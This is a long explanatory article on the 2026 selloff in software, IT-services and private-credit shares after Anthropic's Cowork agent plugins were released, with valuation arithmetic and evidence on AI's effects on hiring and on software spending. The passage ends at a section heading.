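That Monday, investors were also reading a scenario set in 2028, published by Citrini Research, a small firm that writes about the economy and markets. In it, AI improves so fast that well-paid office workers lose their jobs in huge numbers, stop paying their mortgages and bring down the stock market. The scenario reached millions of readers, and the S&P 500 fell. Shares in IBM and Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' computer systems, were among those that fell, while shares in the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. IBM's 13% fall that day therefore has two possible causes, and accounts that attribute all of it to COBOL overstate what is known.

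The scenario reported no new product and no new facts about any company. *The SaaS apocalypse was never coming* (2026) argues that professional software investors must have considered the danger from AI long before, and that the scenario mattered because it gave them all the same moment to sell. That is a guess about motives, but it also fits the events of 3 February, when the plugins had already been public for four days. Investors in Thomson Reuters must already have known that AI could read contracts before they saw a 250-line text file. Citadel Securities, a large share-trading firm, soon published a rebuttal of Citrini's economics.

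### The April low

On 24 February, Anthropic announced partnerships with several of the companies whose shares had fallen, and some of those shares regained part of their losses. The wider recovery did not last, and the software index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its level in late January.

Most of that fall had happened by the day of the Citrini panic. What appears to be the same index had already lost 25% between 12 January and 23 February, so March and April added relatively little. Measuring from late January also leaves out the first losses after Cowork's launch, when IGV fell 6% between 12 and 26 January. After a fall of 26%, shares have to rise by about 35% to recover.

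## How did the fear spread to other countries, lenders and jobs?

In Europe, too, the selling on Tuesday 3 February went well beyond the legal publishers. The Stoxx Europe Software and Computer Services index lost more than 5% that day, Lee and Salve reported, and another 1.9% on Wednesday morning. The credit-records company Experian, the accounting-software company Sage, the London Stock Exchange Group and the education publisher Pearson each fell between 6% and 12% during Tuesday's trading, according to Reuters. RELX's shares fell 14% on Tuesday, a small part of their almost 50% decline since their peak the previous February.

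Capgemini, a French company that builds and runs IT systems for other businesses, closed 9.2% lower. TIS, which does similar work in Japan, fell almost 16% in Tokyo on Wednesday, about twice as much as the security-software company Trend Micro. Clients pay Capgemini and TIS largely for the work of their staff rather than for subscriptions, and investors had begun to doubt how much of that work would remain.

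Asian shares fell again on 24 February, the day after the Citrini panic in New York. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that the Japanese IT company NEC and Oracle's Japanese subsidiary each fell around 6% that morning, while Kingdee, a Chinese maker of business software, fell nearly 10%. Kingdee had already lost more than 12% on 4 February.

Japanese investors talked of "the death of SaaS". Tanabe (2026) points out in *What Does “the Death of SaaS” Mean?* that a similar discussion took place at the end of 2024. That discussion was abstract, but Cowork's plugins gave people something concrete to picture.

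### South Korea

Korean newspapers covered the fall in American shares in detail and then looked for local companies whose shares might fall next. Seulgi Son, a reporter for the site Digital Today, listed seven such companies.

| Company | Main business | Change, 30 January to 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai AutoEver | IT systems, largely for the Hyundai car group | −15.5% |
| Douzone Bizon | Accounting and management software | −14.0% |
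| Hancom | Office documents | −11.0% |
| Naver | Web search and shopping | −9.5% |
| Kakao | Messaging | −8.5% |
| AhnLab | Security software | −7.7% |
| Samsung SDS | IT systems, largely for the Samsung group | −4.4% |

Douzone Bizon and Hancom are the most similar to the American companies in the headlines, and shares in both fell sharply. But none of the 11 plugins had much to do with messaging or antivirus software. Something else was also pulling technology shares down that week. The newsletter Slow News covered Cowork in the same item as a 17% fall in shares of the chipmaker AMD, and fear that AI will work too well gives investors little reason to sell shares in a company that makes the chips AI runs on.

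Bloomingbit, which carries articles from the Korea Economic Daily, described the fear in Korea that one general-purpose AI could replace all the specialised products that businesses use for work such as accounts, contracts and sales. Son stressed that users could direct the plugins in ordinary language, without programming knowledge. On this view, a company would no longer need a separate product for each department, because it could explain each department's work to the same agent.

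Customers could also bring about the same result by using AI to write their own software. Asia Business Daily's *This Time, the Cybersecurity Industry* pointed to a programming contest that Anthropic held for Claude Code's first anniversary. Four of the top five winners were not software developers, and the winners' fields included construction, medicine and music. The article also described another fall linked to Anthropic. On 20 February the company released a tool that searches programs for security flaws, and shares in CrowdStrike, Okta and SailPoint, which sell security software, dropped by 8% to 9%.

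People in the Korean industry were calmer. One official told Son that similar services already existed and that the impact "felt in the field is not large". Another told Asia Business Daily that the market was sorting strong software companies from weak ones. Bloomingbit also quoted Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, calling the idea that AI would replace software illogical, though Nvidia has an interest in investors liking AI.

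Samsung SDS, which fell least of the seven, signed a partnership with Anthropic in July, Edaily reported. SBS Star's *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* describes Samsung SDS supplying Cowork to Samsung Electronics employees.

### India's IT services firms

India's large IT companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, write, test and maintain software for clients around the world. They have traditionally charged for the number of people on a project and the hours they work, so they can lose revenue when AI helps their own staff work faster. For example, if 40 engineers maintain a bank's payment system, each working 160 hours a month at 25 dollars an hour, the bank pays 160,000 dollars a month. If AI tools let 30 engineers do the same job, the bill drops to 120,000 dollars, and the Indian firm has to find other work for the remaining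 ten. This risk differs from that of a SaaS company, which can lose revenue when its customers employ fewer people.

Ambrish Shah, an analyst at Systematix, explained why Anthropic's office agent mattered to Indian IT companies in Kumar M and Tandon (2026), *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%*. He expected clients that used Claude for programming to rely less on large teams of contractors, and thought routine development and testing, the work of new recruits, was most at risk.

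The Nifty IT index follows ten of these companies.

| Period in 2026 | Change in Nifty IT |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 February | −5.8% |
| Week to 6 February | −6.4% |
| Week to 13 February | −8.2% |
| Tuesday 24 February | −4.7% |
| Whole of February | −19.5% |
| Whole of October | +17.7% |
| 1 January to 16 November | −15.7% |

The first of these figures comes from Lee and Salve. The next three come from Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026), Kumar M and Mandayam, and The Financial Express' *IT rout drags Indian markets* (2026). The monthly total comes from Sethuraman's *FPIs sold IT stocks heavily despite positive net inflows in February* (2026), and the last two figures come from Business Standard's *Nifty IT rebounds 21% in over 4 months* (2026).

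The February loss of 21% given in some accounts only runs to the close on the 24th. Rajeswaran (2026) reported the next day that the index was heading for its worst month in nearly 23 years. It regained a little in the last days of February but still had its steepest monthly fall since September 2008.

Foreign investors sold 169 billion rupees' worth of Indian IT shares in February, even as they bought 226 billion rupees' worth (about 2.5 billion dollars) of Indian shares overall, the most in 17 months. They had already sold a record 8.5 billion dollars' worth of IT shares in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's AI push raises analyst concerns over Indian IT services revenues* (2026).

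The revenue most at risk came from application services, which involve building and maintaining clients' software. These services bring in 55% to 60% of revenue at TCS but only about 40% at HCLTech. On 4 February, TCS shares fell 7% and HCLTech shares fell 4.3%, so investors may have given some weight to this difference, although two companies on one day are weak evidence.

The brokerage Motilal Oswal estimated that AI could eliminate 9% to 12% of the industry's revenue over four years, or between 2% and 3% a year. That is much smaller than the 19.5% fall in share prices, but it matters because the industry was already growing slowly. G Chokkalingam, founder of Equinomics Research, told Sethuraman that there would have been no reason to panic if the firms had been growing at 12% or 13% a year. Their growth was in single digits, partly because multinational clients had opened their own technology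 offices in India. A company growing 5% a year would lose more than half its growth if AI took away 3% of its revenue each year.

Kotak Institutional Equities, another Indian brokerage, called the fall "plenty of panic over a little flutter" in the first week of February. By the end of the month, it was factoring in a 3% to 3.5% cut to the industry's revenue from AI, and thought the upper end more likely.

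The bank JPMorgan had a better objection. It called the Indian firms "the plumbers in the tech world" and argued that if companies replaced their SaaS products with programs written by agents, somebody would have to connect those programs to everything else and maintain them. Large companies have often hired Indian firms for this kind of job. The worst outcome for Salesforce could therefore bring new work to Infosys, at least for a few years, so it was odd for investors to sell both for the same reason. The argument fails if agents also become good at connecting and maintaining programs.

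The Indian shares recovered more slowly than American ones. In mid-November Nifty IT was 21% above its level at the end of June but still down 15.7% for the year. That means it was down about 30% for the year at the end of June, more than two months after American software shares reached their low. Business Standard gives easing fears about AI as a major reason for the recovery, along with healthy orders from clients, but analysts called October's rise fragile.

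Reuters reported in September that the firms also increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours, according to the text on Zerodha's *HCL Technologies* page. If the bank in the example pays a fixed sum for a working payment system, the Indian firm keeps the savings when 30 engineers can do the work of 40. But clients know this too, and will ask for a lower price.

According to the same report, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, HCLTech rose 6.2% in a day, and Infosys and TCS each rose more than 4.5%. HCLTech had fallen for eight sessions in a row, so some recovery was likely anyway. Still, investors seem to have treated slower progress at Anthropic as good news for Indian outsourcing.

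### From subscriptions to loans

On 3 February shares in Ares Management, KKR and Blue Owl Capital fell by more than 9%, and those in Apollo and Blackstone by more than 4.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Could Upend Existing Software* (2026). These firms manage other people's money and put some of it into private credit, where a fund lends directly to a company without a bank or a public bond sale.

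Lenders had favoured software companies. These companies own few buildings or machines that a lender could seize, but their customers keep renewing. Blue Owl had increased its investments in the belief that business customers rarely cancel software contracts, because changing systems is a lot of trouble. A lender with this view relies on the renewal rate almost as a bank relies on the value of a house.

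A software company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $70 million has $30 million left to pay interest. If it owes $200 million at 10%, its interest is $20 million a year. If it then loses customers who bring in a tenth of its revenue and its costs stay the same, all its remaining profit goes to the lender. If it loses any more revenue, its earnings won't cover the interest. It may also struggle to replace the loan when it falls due, since a new lender will ask the same questions about renewals.

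Shareholders may gain if AI raises a software company's profits. Lenders get only the agreed interest, however well the company does, so greater uncertainty is nearly always bad for them.

Before Cowork existed, Apollo had already cut the share of its direct lending funds invested in software almost by half during 2025, from about 20% at the start of the year, Bloomberg reported. This is some of the best evidence that professional investors took the threat seriously well before January 2026, though the cut alone does not show how much AI influenced the decision. By early February, Arcmont and Hayfin, two other investment firms, were hiring consultants to look for vulnerable businesses among their holdings.

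Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the default rate in private credit could reach 13% if AI disrupted companies aggressively. This was a bad case, not the likely outcome. Lenders would lose less than 13% of the money they had lent if they recovered some of what defaulting borrowers owed. If they recovered half, they would lose 6.5%.

Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, denied that private credit had a problem and described the trouble as a change in the wider economy. But he added that AI competitors could also threaten established companies whose software serves as a system of record. Lenders would have thought these companies the safest borrowers.

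Blue Owl's shares closed on 3 February at their lowest since September 2023, but that is weak evidence about the loans themselves. Private loans rarely trade, and a borrower with several years left on its loan may keep paying long after investors have lost confidence in it. Blue Owl would also earn less if nervous clients gave it less money to manage, even if every software company repaid in full.

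### Did Cowork lead to layoffs?

Asia Business Daily's *AI Offensive Has Begun*, published in February, called Cowork a starting gun for restructuring at technology companies. Its main evidence was the website Layoffs.fyi's count of 24,818 job cuts at 27 technology companies in January 2026, up from 2,537 at 32 companies a year earlier.

Amazon probably accounts for most of that increase. It announced 16,000 cuts in late January, and if the count includes all of them, the other 26 companies cut about 8,800 jobs. That is more than three times the figure for the previous January, rather than ten times.

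Cowork also launched too late to explain Amazon's cuts. The announcement was an additional round, so the company had started cutting jobs before January, and no employer of its size would plan 16,000 dismissals in two weeks because of a research preview that ran on Macs. Technology job cuts also fell as AI improved, from 264,320 in 2023 to 152,922 in 2024 and 124,201 in 2025, according to Layoffs.fyi.

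Asia Business Daily did not quote Amazon on its reasons for the dismissals. The link to AI came from an Amazon employee's anonymous post on Blind, a discussion site for workers, which said that "they say two people can do" what once took ten. Unnamed people in the Korean IT industry added that demand for junior programmers had weakened. They may well be right, but hiring in Korea does not show why Amazon dismissed anyone. India TV's *Why Claude Cowork launch sent shockwaves through global tech markets* (2026) reported talk of layoffs on social media in India, although TCS and Infosys had announced none at the time.

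Even in 2025, AI was the stated reason for only a minority of cuts. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) counts about 184,000 layoffs by October, of which 50,184, or 27%, were directly related to AI and automation. The chipmaker Intel cut the most jobs, 33,900, and cited costs and a restructuring after years of setbacks. This count covers fewer months than the Layoffs.fyi total for 2025 but is about 60,000 higher, so the two sources must define a technology layoff differently.

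A company's own explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. An employer with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, while one that has replaced people with AI may prefer to keep quiet. Layoff counts also exclude graduates whom companies would have hired in 2023 but did not hire in 2026.

### Fewer job advertisements

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studies hiring using 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies in the United States. It uses share prices to measure how strongly agents affect each company.

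They tracked how much work people gave to agents each week, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They counted a response as an agent's if it ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to read a file or run a program. They then compared weekly growth in agent use with each company's share returns over 26 weeks, after adjusting for the overall market. A company gets a high score if its shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use grew quickly.

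The clearest test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. The researchers fixed each company's score just before that date and tracked its job advertisements afterwards. Before the release, growth in job advertisements did not differ significantly between companies with high and low scores. From October onwards, the high scorers advertised less than the low scorers every month. A score one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) was associated with 4.7% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. Where one company advertised 100 jobs, an otherwise similar company with the higher score would have advertised about 95.

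Advertisements for junior jobs, those requiring less than six years' experience, grew 4.9% less at the higher-scoring company. The researchers found no significant effect on senior posts, and advertised wages did not fall.

These results fit other evidence that AI reduces hiring before it leads to dismissals. Borri and colleagues cite payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In Japan, where workers are scarce, Tanabe expects the important question to be whether companies can retrain and reassign people instead of letting them go. In Korea, about seven in ten companies reported that AI had replaced roughly 10% of their tasks, according to Cho's *S. Korea* (2026). Replacing that share of tasks seldom eliminates the same share of jobs, but it can make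 it easier for companies to leave vacancies unfilled.

The method has weaknesses. The scores must contain a lot of noise, because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and agents made up less than a tenth of its traffic just before the release. Another event in the autumn of 2025 could also have affected the high-scoring companies more than the rest.

Even if the effect is real, it began more than three months before Cowork came out. It also appears in a different group of companies from those in the layoff stories. Hiring was weaker at companies with high scores, which investors expected to gain from agents. Their shares tended to rise as people used agents more, and they later reported more use of AI in their own businesses. A software company whose shares fell whenever agents advanced would have had a low score.

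## Why would an AI agent make a software company worth less?

Software shares fell while the companies' profits were growing. Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, reported on 17 February that the software index was 26.8% below its high of the past year, while analysts' forecasts of the same companies' earnings over the next 12 months were at a record. This can happen because a share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, and next year's profits are a small part of that.

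### What slower growth does to a price

A simple formula shows how much the later years matter. Cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its costs and investing in the business. If it grows at the same rate every year forever, then, as the finance professor Damodaran teaches it:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand for taking the risk. At 10%, they will pay $100 today for an expected $110 in a year.

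Suppose investors expect a company's cash flow to be $1 next year and to grow 6% a year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth 1 divided by 0.04, or $25. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 1 divided by 0.06, or about $16.70. That is a third less, although next year's cash flow is still $1. Cash flow the year after would be only slightly lower, at $1.04 instead of $1.06, but twenty years on, it would be $2.19 instead of $3.21.

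Goldman Sachs estimated that if investors cut their long-term growth forecast by one percentage point, fast-growing companies would lose about 29% of their value and slow-growing ones about 10%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets* (2026). Goldman also found that profits more than ten years away made up about 75% of the value of the S&P 500. On recent earnings calls, only 5% of the index's companies had discussed financial figures more than five years ahead.

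NYU Stern's *The Little Book of Valuation* explains several of the formula's serious limits. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so a rule of thumb caps the growth rate at the interest rate on safe government bonds. In late January 2026 the ten-year US rate was 4.2%, so the 6% in the example was too high to last. The results also become absurd as growth approaches the discount rate. At 9% growth the company is worth $100, at 9.9% it is worth $1,000, and at 10% the formula gives no answer.

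Growth also costs money. A company that expects to grow more slowly can hire fewer salespeople and programmers, which leaves more cash for its owners. If that raised next year's cash flow from $1 to $1.20, the company in the example would be worth $20, a fall of a fifth instead of a third. The formula also assumes that the company never closes, which some sellers of software shares had begun to doubt.

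For these reasons analysts usually forecast the first few years one by one and use the formula only for the rest, which they call the terminal value. Breakingviews, the commentary service of Reuters, ran this calculation backwards for ServiceNow to find out what growth its price implied. GMT8 Press' *Under the impact of AI, is the software industry moving towards "zombification"?* (2026) gives the steps:

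1. ServiceNow's business was worth $105 billion at its market price.
2. Analysts expected its yearly cash flow to rise from $5.8 billion in 2026 to $10.3 billion in 2029. At a discount rate of 10%, the cash from those years was worth $27 billion.
3. The other $78 billion, about three-quarters of the total, had to come from 2030 onwards.
4. To justify that sum, cash flow had to grow by 0.9% a year after 2029.

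A year earlier, when ServiceNow was worth about $200 billion, the same method gave 5.7%. The company had since lost almost half its value, even though analysts still expected its cash flow to grow by more than three-quarters in three years.

The median for the 76 software, data and professional-service companies in the study was also 0.9%, well below inflation. These prices implied stagnation for most of the companies and collapse for only a few. The calculation is rough because it uses one discount rate for every company and relies on analysts' forecasts that investors may no longer have believed. If investors expected less cash before 2030 than the analysts did, they must have assumed faster growth afterwards.

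Even a declining software company can be worth a lot. Jefferies estimated what such companies would be worth if they stopped spending on sales and new products and only collected money from the customers who stayed. Some shares, including SAP's, were trading close to that value.

### Fewer seats

AI agents could reduce a software company's cash flow in four ways. Customers could need fewer seats, build their own tools, reach the software only through an agent, or move to new rivals that cheap coding has made possible.

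The effect of losing seats is the easiest to calculate. A customer with 1,000 seats at $100 a month each pays $1.2 million a year. If agents let it manage with 20% fewer people, it needs only 800 seats and pays $960,000. The software company's costs barely change, so nearly all of the lost $240,000 comes out of its profit. To recover the revenue, it would have to raise its price by 25%, to $125 a seat.

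Suppose instead that the 200 seats disappear gradually over five years, a loss of about 4.4% a year. If the software company had planned to raise its price by 6% a year, its revenue from this customer will now grow by about 1.4% a year. For a company that investors valued on 6% growth, that means a bigger cut in value than in the first example.

But the customer has saved much more than $240,000. If each of the 200 employees cost $60,000 a year, the customer saves $12 million, and the 25% price increase would take back only 2% of that. So a software company can sell fewer seats without losing revenue if its product is hard to replace. Software companies can also charge for what the agents do, and *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) predicts that most established ones will keep a subscription and charge extra for AI use.

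Early evidence did not show customers abandoning software they paid for by the seat. Ramp (2026), which sells payment cards and spending software to businesses, found that per-seat fees had grown as a share of revenue at traditional software companies. Among customers buying software to manage sales and customer records, 76% used Salesforce, up three percentage points in a year. That figure would not reveal smaller orders, because a customer that cut its seats from 1,000 to 800 would still count as a user.

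### Home-made tools and new rivals

Customers could use coding agents to write the tools they now rent, though *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after it is first written. Even if few customers build replacements, a plausible threat to do so could help them negotiate lower prices at renewal.

Clouded Judgement's *Software is Dead...Again!* (2026), a newsletter issue from the day Anthropic released the plugins, doubts that customers will replace much software themselves and instead expects existing software companies to face more competition from new ones. Agents make programs much cheaper to write, so many more companies can offer similar products, and buyers can choose among them on price.

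According to the newsletter, the median listed cloud software company spent 37% of its revenue on sales and marketing, and needed 36 months to earn back the cost of winning a customer. If a rival takes that customer after three years, the company has made nothing from the sale. More competition would probably also raise the cost of winning new customers.

Established companies can use coding agents too. The median company spent 23% of its revenue on research and development, so if agents halved that cost, its profit margin would rise by more than 11 percentage points. But its rivals would make the same saving, and competition might force them all to pass much of it on to customers.

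New companies were still small in the market for customer-records software. Attio, a start-up that built its product around AI, had 4% adoption in Ramp's data, but that was twice its share a year earlier.

### When people stop opening the software

Suppose a sales manager wants a list of customers the company hasn't contacted in a month. The manager could open Salesforce, set some filters and read through the results. With an agent, the manager can instead ask Claude, which reads the Salesforce records through a connector and writes the list. The company still pays Salesforce to hold the data, but the manager has no reason to use its interface.

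Matthew Martino, a software analyst at Goldman Sachs, described this fear in the bank's *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026). He wrote that if agents become the main way people do their work, older products "could be relegated to passive data stores". Their makers would then find it harder to charge high prices.

Part of the reason is that people get used to software. A company with thousands of employees who know one product's menus will accept a price increase to avoid retraining them. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026) cites Ali Ghodsi, head of the data company Databricks, who argues that software companies lose this protection when people can give instructions in ordinary language. An agent can learn a new product's menus in minutes or work without them.

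A software company can offer its own agent, but that is a less attractive business than the old one. Every answer from an AI model costs money to produce, as *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs almost nothing. The paper also predicts that customers will switch between agents very easily, so competition would keep the price of agents low.

Martino thought investors were applying these worries too broadly. The most exposed products are simple interfaces to data, especially when customers pay per user. A system of record that also controls approvals and legal compliance is much harder to bypass. For example, an agent can prepare a payment, but the company still needs a reliable record of who was allowed to approve it.

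In 2026 many software companies were raising prices. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* reports an analysis of a forecast that world software spending would grow by 14.7% that year. According to that analysis, about nine percentage points of the growth would come from higher prices for software that customers already had. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* (2026) likewise describes software companies changing contract terms in their favour. This suggests that software companies have not yet lost their pricing power, although customers who feel trapped have more reason to try an agent.

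### A forward multiple of 18

Investors often compare shares by their forward multiple, the price divided by the earnings per share expected over the next 12 months. In mid-January the Morgan Stanley basket had a forward multiple of 18, according to The Decoder. Its average over the previous ten years was above 55.

As a rough guide, if all earnings reach shareholders as cash, the formula implies that at a multiple of 18 the discount rate is about 5.6 percentage points higher than the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10%, that means growth of 4.4% a year forever. A multiple of 55 implies growth of 8.2% a year forever, which is impossible. The old average made sense only if investors expected some years of very fast growth before a slowdown, or if current profits were unusually low.

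Low profits were common because many software companies spent nearly everything they earned on growth. A company worth $5.5 billion with a profit of $100 million has a multiple of 55. If its profit triples and its share price stays the same, the multiple falls to about 18 without shareholders losing any money. The basket's share prices fell by about 24% between the start of 2025 and mid-January 2026, which by itself would lower a multiple of 55 only to about 42. Most of the gap between 55 and 18 must therefore have come from rising profits and from share price falls before 2025, and very little from the week of Cowork's launch.

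Other groups of software shares also became much cheaper. In March, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that a Goldman Sachs software basket was trading at almost the S&P 500's multiple of 21. A month later, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported similar falls for the index IGV tracks and even lower multiples at Salesforce and Adobe.

| Shares | Date in 2026 | Forward multiple | Earlier level | Source |
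|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley basket | Mid-January | 18 | Above 55, ten-year average | The Decoder |
| Software index | 17 February | 22.7 | 32.6, late October 2025 | Dhillon |
| Goldman Sachs software basket | 11 March | 22 | 52, ten-year average | Advisor Perspectives |
| Index that IGV follows | 15 April | About 21 | 34, ten-year average | Advisor Perspectives |
| Salesforce | 15 April | Under 13 | 45, ten-year average | Advisor Perspectives |
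| Adobe | 15 April | Under 10 | 30, ten-year average | Advisor Perspectives |

Despite these low multiples, the shares may not have been a bargain, because software companies were still more expensive relative to their growth than before the pandemic. In late January the median company in Clouded Judgement's list was worth 4.1 times its expected revenue for the next year, the lowest in ten years, but its revenue was expected to grow by only 12%. When the newsletter divided each company's revenue multiple by its growth rate, the median was 0.35, compared with an average of 0.28 before the pandemic.

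Sherwood News wrote in January that investors seeking fast growth were losing interest in software, while those seeking cheap shares found that many software companies still cost more than the average S&P 500 company. In May, even when summarising the optimists' case, Fortune (2026) noted that nobody was promising a return to the highest old valuations.

### How uncertainty affects the multiple

A multiple can also fall when investors expect the same growth but are less sure of it, because they may then demand a higher return. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 12% and expected growth stays at 4%, the value of a company with $1 of cash flow falls by a quarter, from $16.70 to $12.50. Martino accepted that AI justified some increase in the discount rate.

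But more uncertainty about growth can make a share worth more in the same formula, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. At a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth $12.50 with 2% growth and $25 with 6% growth, an average of $18.75. That is more than the $16.70 it would be worth if growth were certain to be 4%, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

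Most of the new possibilities were bad for software companies. Clouded Judgement argued that investors, who had long counted on renewals, now had to allow for the chance that a company would one day be worth nothing. A 20% chance of that happening soon would cut the value of a $16.70 share to about $13.40. Such a risk lowers expected cash flow without changing the discount rate, but investors often account for it by using a higher rate.

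Investors also could not easily avoid the risk by owning many different shares, which protects against one company's bad luck but not against something that hurts hundreds of companies together. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which a new technology at first affects only a few small companies. As it nears wide use, its risks spread to the whole economy, investors demand higher returns, and share prices fall at both old and new companies. They found patterns that fit the model in American railway shares before the Civil War and internet shares around 2000.

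Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute part of this. The original model produces a bubble in the new companies' shares when everyone has only one fixed date on which to decide whether to adopt the technology. If people can adopt it at any time, the risk builds up gradually and, with the model's standard settings, those share prices never fall. Gutierrez and Ready also find that technology companies' profits fell sharply when the internet bubble burst, so higher discount rates were not needed to explain the crash.

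Their criticism concerns companies that sell the new technology, so it doesn't address what happens to older software companies. In February 2026 the older companies' expected earnings were rising while their shares fell. Either a higher discount rate or slower expected growth in the distant future would produce that pattern. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rates, so a share price alone cannot show which one changed.

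### Bank of America's objection

On 3 February, the day of the worst selling in legal shares, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya and his team called the market's fears "internally inconsistent" in a note. They wrote that investors were selling chipmakers in case AI spending earned poor returns, and software companies in case AI replaced their products. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," they wrote, as quoted in *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Julia Wang of Nomura made the same objection later that month.

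The objection is a good one against extreme fears. If agents did most office work, they would need enormous computing power, so it would be strange for spending on it to collapse. Arya's team expected AI spending to quadruple to $1.2 trillion by 2030. They compared the selling to that of January 2025 over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a panic they considered overblown.

But a technology can be very useful without making much money for those who fund it. Suppose the customer that cut 200 seats, saving $240,000 a year on software, buys Claude for its remaining 800 employees at $20 a month each. Anthropic receives $192,000 a year, which is less than the software company lost, and has to pay for computing out of it. Anthropic could try to charge more, since the customer is also saving $12 million in salaries, but it has competitors with similar products. If they keep prices low, most of the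 benefit stays with the customer, while the same AI reduces the software company's revenue and earns the data centre's owner a poor return.

*The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* agrees with Arya on this point. It estimates that AI services directly brought in about $25 billion a year, while companies spent more than $400 billion a year on the infrastructure, and argues that returns would already be enormous if agents were replacing software on a large scale. This is reasonable evidence that agents were not doing so in March 2026, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, the period that worried people selling ServiceNow shares.

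Two outcomes that cannot happen together can also lower prices together, because a share price reflects the chances of each. Suppose investors consider three possible futures:

| Outcome | Value of a software share | Value of a data-centre share |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops moderately | $100 | $100 |
| AI disappoints | $100 | $40 |
| Agents replace much software | $40 | $120 |

If the moderate outcome has an 80% chance and the two extreme outcomes have 10% each, the software share is worth $94 and the data-centre share $96. If the chance of each extreme outcome rises to 25%, the prices fall to $85 and $90. Both prices can therefore fall without any investor believing that AI will both fail and take over.

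Microsoft's results, which set off the fall in its shares on 29 January, may have given investors a reason to worry about AI spending, and the plugins then a reason to worry about software. Later in February, another Bank of America note discussed both worries together, according to Fortune (2026).

Arya's argument works best for the chipmakers. The release of a popular AI tool is no reason to think that AI will disappoint, so it should not have lowered their shares. They are paid even if the data centres that buy their chips later earn very little. Lichtenberg replied that chip shares were already priced for years of double-digit growth, so any new doubt could justify selling. That could explain a fall after a big chip buyer issued a weak forecast, but an agent that led more offices to use AI would normally increase chip orders.

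## Can AI agents replace the software that companies buy?

In January 2026, two analysts argued that Cowork would not replace the software of companies whose shares were falling. Arjun Bhatia of the investment bank William Blair called it "the latest Boogeyman in software", according to Dow Jones' *The Software Selloff "Seems Overdone." How the Stocks Can Bounce Back*. Bhatia thought that tools such as Cowork and ChatGPT were very good for research and personal productivity, but that established software makers had the customers' data, offered a broad range of functions and were firmly embedded in how companies worked. Siti Panigrahi of Mizuho defended Intuit, arguing that tax filing was too complex, and mistakes in it too costly, for people to hand it to a general-purpose agent.

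Both analysts were judging a research preview that ran only on Macs. Agents improved a great deal over the next eleven months.

### The case for replacement

Companies rarely use every feature of the software they pay for. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes an organisation that buys a professional image editor but only crops pictures, removes backgrounds and exports files. An in-house tool that did those three jobs could replace the editor for that organisation, even if it was useless to everyone else.

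Late-2026 agents can build tools of this size. On Vibe Code Bench, a model has up to five hours to make a web application from a short description, and the recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86% and 92%. The score is the average share of functions that worked in each application, so the share of applications that worked completely was lower. Programming with AI also became much cheaper. The cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a programming test, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

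Agents can also do longer jobs. The research group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Malo and colleagues calculate that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, rising from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026. In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

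A home-made tool can also fit the company better. The Phoenix Architecture's *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* (2026) describes a company with an unusual sales process. Until recently it would have bought Salesforce and changed its process to match, because writing its own system would have cost millions and produced something worse. If agents make custom software cheap, thousands of companies no longer have to change how they work to suit one product. The article predicts that software companies will still host the data, keep it secure and follow changes in regulation, while each customer has its own application on top.

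Sometimes an agent can do the work itself by moving between the systems a company already has, so nobody needs to build new software. The technology advisory firm Gartner (2026) estimates that this puts up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about 20% of spending on SaaS applications. The $234 billion may be a total for several years, because Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* cites a projection of $576 billion for all SaaS spending in 2029, and 20% of that is only about $115 billion. Gartner's George Brocklehurst called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Money at risk can also move to another software company.

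Software companies could lose a lot of revenue even if customers don't abandon any product completely. Klotz thinks customers are more likely to replace single modules and keep the core. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year for a system that holds its customer records and $300,000 for extra modules. If it builds its own version of half the modules, the software company loses $150,000 a year, nearly a fifth of its revenue from that customer.

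### The cost of keeping a tool running

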